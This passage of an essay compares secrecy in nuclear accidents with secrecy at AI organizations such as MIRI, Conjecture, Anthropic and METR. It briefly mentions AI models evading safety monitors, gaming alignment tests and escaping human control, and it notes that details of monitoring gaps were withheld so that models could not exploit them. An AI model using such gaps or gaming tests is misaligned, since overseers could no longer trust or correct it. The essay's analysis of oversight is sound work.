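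The reaction continued for nearly twenty hours. The plant had no criticality alarm system, because its license treated such an accident as not credible, and experts had to bring neutron detectors from nearby facilities. Water in the tank's cooling jacket was helping to sustain the reaction, so teams took turns opening the pipes from outside the building. They stopped the reaction by forcing the water out with argon gas. Two of the workers died, and about 200 residents had to leave their homes.

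McLaughlin and colleagues blame the accident partly on weak understanding at every level of JCO. In particular, people there did not realize that 45 liters of solution, though far from critical in the storage columns, could go critical in the tank. They also blame pressure to work efficiently and officials who reviewed the plant poorly because they thought an accident was impossible.

Tokaimura offers the strongest support for Feynman among these accidents. Someone who knew why the batches were small would have known not to pour seven of them into one wide tank. But a higher drain would have removed the reason for using that tank, and a narrower tank would have made the mistake harmless. Military secrecy did not keep the physics from the workers, so lifting secrecy does not by itself ensure that workers learn it.

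### The wartime safety record

A defender of compartmentalization could point out that the Manhattan Project was quite safe to work for. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Safety* (2014), the project had 62 deaths and 3,879 disabling injuries between January 1943 and June 1945, a record about 62 percent better than private industry's. The National Safety Council gave the project an award in December 1945.

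These figures are weak evidence about criticality. Most of the project's work involved familiar industrial hazards such as high voltage and toxic chemicals, and an electrician could learn that a cable was deadly without knowing what the plant produced. The count also ends two months before Daghlian's accident. It would also miss slow harm from radiation, since the project's medical chief, Stafford Warren, thought normal industrial practice was good enough unless there was proof of prompt, clear-cut injury.

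The absence of fatal criticality accidents at the wartime plants also doesn't show that their precautions worked. McLaughlin and colleagues found no reported accident in any processing plant during roughly the first decade of such work, which they attribute mainly to the small quantities involved. A short clean record could also be luck. A plant with a one-in-five chance of a fatal accident each year would still have a 64 percent chance of getting through two years without one.

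### Safe vessels, written rules and trained people

From the late 1950s to the mid-1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union each had about one criticality accident a year in their processing plants. The rate then fell to about one every ten years. McLaughlin and colleagues attribute the drop to safely shaped vessels, specialist safety staff, better data on critical masses and written standards. These were introduced over the same years, so it is not possible to tell from the drop in accidents how much each one contributed.

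The individual accidents show more clearly what each protection can do. A narrow pipe works even when the person filling it knows nothing about neutrons, which is why replacing unsafe vessels was so valuable. By 1968 Soviet plants had replaced more than 95 percent of them. Written rules can also protect people who do not understand the physics, as long as the rules cover what happens in practice, but the 1957 rules at Mayak did not. Understanding helps people notice what the rules have missed. It did not stop Daghlian's hand from slipping, and it may have led Slotin and the Mayak experimenters to trust their own judgment too much.

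The people who know this record best take operators' understanding seriously. McLaughlin and colleagues recommend teaching operators the reasons for their procedures and giving them authority to stop work. Malenfant ranks operators' experience and diligence above every other safeguard, though he also wants at least two independent safety mechanisms in each experiment. The evidence for such advice is partly guesswork, because investigators seldom recorded what operators were thinking. Accident reviews also leave out the untrained crews who followed their instructions for years without harm, so they cannot show how much training reduces the risk.

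Even safely designed equipment must be run by people who understand it. At a fuel plant in Novosibirsk, Russia, two flat tanks had a design thickness of 100 millimeters, thin enough to prevent a chain reaction. The plant later switched from 36 percent to 90 percent enriched uranium without consulting the regulator. Over the years the tanks bulged, in places to 132 millimeters, while uranium settled inside them. In 1996 workers found a uranium deposit in a nearby vessel that had been forming for more than ten years. They did not check the tanks for uranium, mainly because the safety limits did not require it. The tanks went critical on May 15, 1997, but nobody was hurt.

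## The lesson applied to secrecy in AI organizations

People who write about the dangers of AI often argue about secrecy, and several draw on the Manhattan Project, but none appears to have used the Oak Ridge story. Chemists have retold it as a lesson in plant safety. In one online discussion of whether a secret AI project is possible, someone recommended the memoir that contains the story, but as a guide to how the wartime project stayed hidden.

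The nearest arguments come from writing about infohazards, meaning true information whose spread could cause harm or enable someone to cause it.

### Viruses and war plans

In *Bioinfohazards*, Crawford, Adamson and Ladish weigh the danger of spreading biological knowledge against the danger of hiding it. In one hypothetical example, researchers learn that a new virus is more dangerous than anyone had thought. They keep quiet because they fear the finding could inspire someone to make a weapon, so laboratories that handle the virus never update their safety procedures. This closely resembles what happened at Y-12, where officers judged the danger by a figure that did not apply to uranium in water.

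They call compartmentalization "information siloing" and worry mainly about a different danger, that a company might farm out laboratory work in pieces that each look harmless but together make a dangerous organism. Their real-world examples are weak evidence for this. In one, The Guardian had part of the smallpox genome delivered to a home address, which suggests that the seller screened orders badly, not that its staff were siloed.

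Ordinary talk between scientists provides a better example. In the early 1970s a graduate student told other students that her laboratory, run by Paul Berg, might use a virus to put bacterial DNA into mammalian cells. A biologist named Pollack then reminded Berg that the virus causes tumors in small animals. According to Crawford and colleagues, the laboratory had not fully thought through the dangers. Pollack could raise the problem because he had heard about another laboratory's plans, much as Segrè noticed the green bottle because he was walking through a plant that wasn't his own.

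Gentzel's *Lessons from the Cold War on Information Hazards* describes nuclear planners who lacked facts that other parts of the government held. Under President Truman, top officials outside the Atomic Energy Commission did not know how many nuclear weapons the country had. In the 1950s the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, made war plans with little outside criticism. Its planners ignored many known effects of nuclear weapons, and nobody gave them war aims they could use to work out how many weapons were enough. Analysts at the RAND Corporation found problems with the strategy of attacking Soviet forces, but the Command did not disclose its intelligence capabilities, so it could dismiss their findings too confidently.

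Secrecy was only part of the trouble. President Eisenhower learned that the plans were excessive, yet he commissioned no study of the lasting environmental effects of such an attack. Gentzel would keep compartments but draw them around small objectives instead of agencies, define clearly what is secret, and encourage criticism among the people inside. He argues that anyone who can't be trusted with the facts needed to make a plan should not be planning.

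### MIRI's rule against asking

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that works on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, a researcher who worked there from 2015 to 2017 recalls that MIRI became very secretive as its leaders came to expect human-level AI sooner. Many colleagues had secret projects, and the researcher learned almost nothing about them. MIRI told researchers not to ask one another what they were working on, because someone might then have to reveal that they had a secret project. Instead, they were supposed to talk to an executive, who could connect people doing similar work.

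Some readers of this account thought it reasonable for MIRI to hide research from the public but not from colleagues. If MIRI wanted careful people to stay ahead of careless ones, its researchers needed to think well together, and going through an executive would slow them down. Another objection was that the rule protected very little, because knowing that a colleague has a secret project reveals almost nothing about how to build AI. MIRI could therefore have let people say that they had a secret project without describing it.

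Defenders replied that military and intelligence organizations routinely work this way. Even trustworthy people sometimes let things slip, and narrow access limits how much one slip reveals. The rules may also need to be in place before there are any secrets, because researchers may already have talked about an idea by the time they recognize it as dangerous. The rule was compulsory, but one reader suggested that some researchers liked it because keeping quiet is easier than remembering what one may say.

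People who had done classified work said that employees who admitted to money or mental health problems could lose their security clearance, and sometimes their job. This gives employees a reason to hide the problems that security staff most need to know about.

The MIRI account is one person's recollection, published years later, and the rule it describes led to no known accident. It is better evidence for the wartime scientists' complaint that compartmentalization slows research than for Feynman's point about safety. Still, the rule shared a weakness with the secrecy at Oak Ridge. Executives can connect two researchers only if they know that one has information the other needs, and a researcher who is unaware of a danger will not think to mention it to them.

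### Conjecture's access lists

Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) took the milder option that MIRI's critics proposed, at least on this point. Employees of Conjecture, an alignment company, could say that they were on a secret project, but nothing more. The policy covered only information that might speed the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do any mental work at least as well as the best people. This included code that trained AI systems faster, and even the company's interest in a published technique, because that interest might draw attention to the technique.

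The policy sorted projects into three levels.

| Level | Who could know | Who had to agree to move it down a level |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | People named on a written list, including the coordinator | Every project member and the coordinator |
| Private | Members of named groups, such as the company or another organization | Every project member, plus a strong majority of trusted outsiders |
| Public | Anyone | Not applicable |

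Connor Leahy, who ran the company, was the coordinator and had access to every secret and private project. To add someone to a secret, a member consulted the project leader and gave the others a chance to object. Leahy settled any disagreement and could veto even a unanimous choice. Any new project that might conceivably make AI more capable was supposed to start out secret.

Conjecture defended these limits with a calculation. If each of 30 people has a 95 percent chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all of them do is 0.95 to the 30th power, or about 21 percent. If each person's chance is 99 percent, the result is 74 percent, and if it is 90 percent, the result is 4 percent. The calculation assumes that people leak independently of one another.

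The same arithmetic gives an estimate of how much secrecy lowers the chance of catching a serious flaw in a plan. Suppose each person who knows about the plan has a 5 percent chance of noticing the flaw. The chance that at least one of them notices it is 79 percent if thirty people know about the plan, but only 14 percent if three do.

Conjecture's staff recognized that people need information to coordinate, oversee one another's work and avoid duplicating it. They restricted whole projects rather than single ideas because a few big secrets are easier to manage than many small ones. They accepted that this would hide more than necessary, which could easily include a safety warning. Project members could share a particular fact more widely only if everyone who knew the secret agreed, and the policy provided no faster route for urgent dangers.

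Leahy's access to everything gave some protection against a repeat of Oak Ridge, where at first no one person knew both the physics and the plant. But he would have had to connect the facts himself. The policy also told staff to share secrets by word of mouth and avoid writing them down where possible. This makes leaks less likely, but warnings can also get lost, like the one the night supervisor at Y-12 left out of the log in 1958.

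### What METR saw at Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes reports on the risks they pose but keeps fuller versions private. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, three researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, read the private version of the August 2026 report. Their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. The researchers' best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one. Examples withheld from the public led them to think that Anthropic monitored its models less effectively than the public evidence suggested.

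According to a blog post about the report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic withheld information about the weaknesses in its monitoring to keep it out of search indexes and AI training data. Anthropic was presumably worried that a model could learn about the weaknesses and exploit them. Groves did not have this problem, because publishing information about uranium does not change how it behaves.

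The case differs from Oak Ridge in who lacked the information. Anthropic's report described the weaknesses, so at least some of its staff knew about them. Outsiders did not, and those who relied on the public version would have trusted the monitoring too much. The case is therefore evidence about how well the public can judge a company's safety, but it provides little evidence about whether secrecy made Anthropic's employees less careful.

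Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but it made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues did not change their conclusions after receiving its comments. METR then got much closer access. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Evaluators Employee-Level Access* (Akinai, 2026, in Japanese) reports that on October 15 Anthropic announced it had begun letting six METR staff use its internal systems almost as freely as its own risk team does. They also received company computers and workspace, and Anthropic could not veto publication of their risk analysis.

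### A secret AGI project

Some forecasters expect much tighter secrecy around the first AGI. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, a post on the AI Futures Project's blog, describes a project run by company leaders and part of the US government. The author expects them to hide AGI for months while using it to build even stronger systems. Only a few teams, plus leaders and security staff, would know what the newest systems could do.

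This would leave a few dozen people to find out whether those systems were aligned. A similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which of their warnings to take seriously. The government would hesitate to consult outside experts, since each one might leak. Los Alamos was also closed to outsiders, but it had gathered so many leading physicists that they could criticize one another's work much more than a few dozen people could.

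The author once opposed openness because it might make rivals race harder, but now thinks they will race about as hard as they can anyway. The author also expects the Chinese government to find out what is going on, and notes that the Manhattan Project kept its secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

The proposed remedy is for developers to publish the best test scores of their internal systems and give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to them, without releasing the models themselves. Developers would also publish a safety case, an argued explanation of why the work does not endanger the public, and let employees criticize it openly without asking permission. The author estimates that this would bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to the problem.

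The proposal sets no rules for what teams inside the project should tell one another. Publication would help indirectly, since engineers on one team could read what another team published. But a warning too sensitive to publish could still stay inside one team. Gentzel's advice to draw compartments around objectives and encourage criticism within them addresses this problem more directly.

*Are you really in a race?* draws a different warning from nuclear history. Scientists pushed for the Manhattan Project because they believed they were racing Germany, but Germany decided against a similar project in 1942. American missile builders made the same mistake about the Soviet Union in the late 1950s. For AGI, the paper advises making sure the race is real and being careful when people emphasize secrecy. Fear of a rival is a main justification for secrecy, and staff who know only their own part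 of a project are poorly placed to check whether that fear is justified.

### When nobody knows the answer

Oak Ridge could fix its problem within months because scientists at Los Alamos already understood the physics that Feynman explained, but in AI, perhaps nobody has the answer.

Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. Companies report results on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to game the tests. Letting a company's teams share all their information with each other would not answer this question.

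A closer parallel is the wartime fear among some physicists that the first atomic explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. They did calculations, argued about them and concluded that the test was safe. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* predicts similar arguments inside an AGI project, but with "fewer calculations and more speculation". The physicists could work from well-tested laws, whereas AI researchers have no comparable laws for predicting what goals a system will acquire in training.

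Openness can still help when nobody knows the answer, but the benefit is less certain. One informed visitor was enough to spot the hazard at Oak Ridge. When the hazard is unknown, openness may lead more people to try more tests and criticize each other's reasoning, though they could all miss the same thing.

Feynman's lesson from Oak Ridge applies with little change to some AI hazards. For example, one team may know that a monitor misses certain behavior while another team relies on that monitor.

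### When a safety finding helps build stronger AI

Feynman could separate the safety facts from the bomb's design. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* argues that most useful alignment research is harder to separate from capabilities research. To direct an AI system toward the right goals, researchers have to understand it better, and that understanding also suggests ways to make it more capable. The paper even predicts that the first big gains in capability will come before the first big gains in alignment. Conjecture gave a similar reason for its policy, saying that its staff might discover how to make AI more capable while studying how to align it.

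METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters for safety because faster progress could leave less time to find and fix dangerous behavior, but the details could also help competitors. Anthropic let METR publish its broadest conclusions but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. Some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what they hid.

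Some safety information is easier to separate from capabilities information. Knowing that a rival's monitor misses some behavior does little to help a company train a stronger model, though it could help a model evade the monitor. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* likewise argues that the arguments in a safety case would not help foreign competitors move faster.

A company might also warn its engineers against a training method without explaining why the method works or what goes wrong. This is close to what the colonel wanted at Oak Ridge, and it has the same drawback. Engineers who know only that one method is forbidden may not recognize the same danger in another.

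### Telling a cleared few

An organization can also limit the harm from disclosure by telling only a few trusted people. Feynman's lecture was a disclosure of this kind, to selected staff inside a secret plant. METR's access to Anthropic extends the idea to outsiders.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is an example of what this can achieve. After using the private report and other internal data, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. This gave the public a second opinion on evidence it could not see. METR could also disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

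Cotra thinks outside evaluators can do valuable work but argues that safety standards can't develop from judgments that nobody else can examine. A financial auditor can inspect a company's books in private because accountants broadly agree on how to keep them. AI companies don't yet make standardized claims about risk that an evaluator could simply confirm or refute.

METR's experience supports her. Much of the redacted evidence in the acceleration study had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very uncertain about it. A few people with full access may be enough to find a specific fault, such as a gap in monitoring, but they are less likely to settle a question when the evidence is ambiguous, and other experts can't check how they weighed it. Feynman gave the Oak Ridge engineers a method for making their own estimates, but readers of METR's conclusions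 can't make their own assessment of evidence that Anthropic has redacted.
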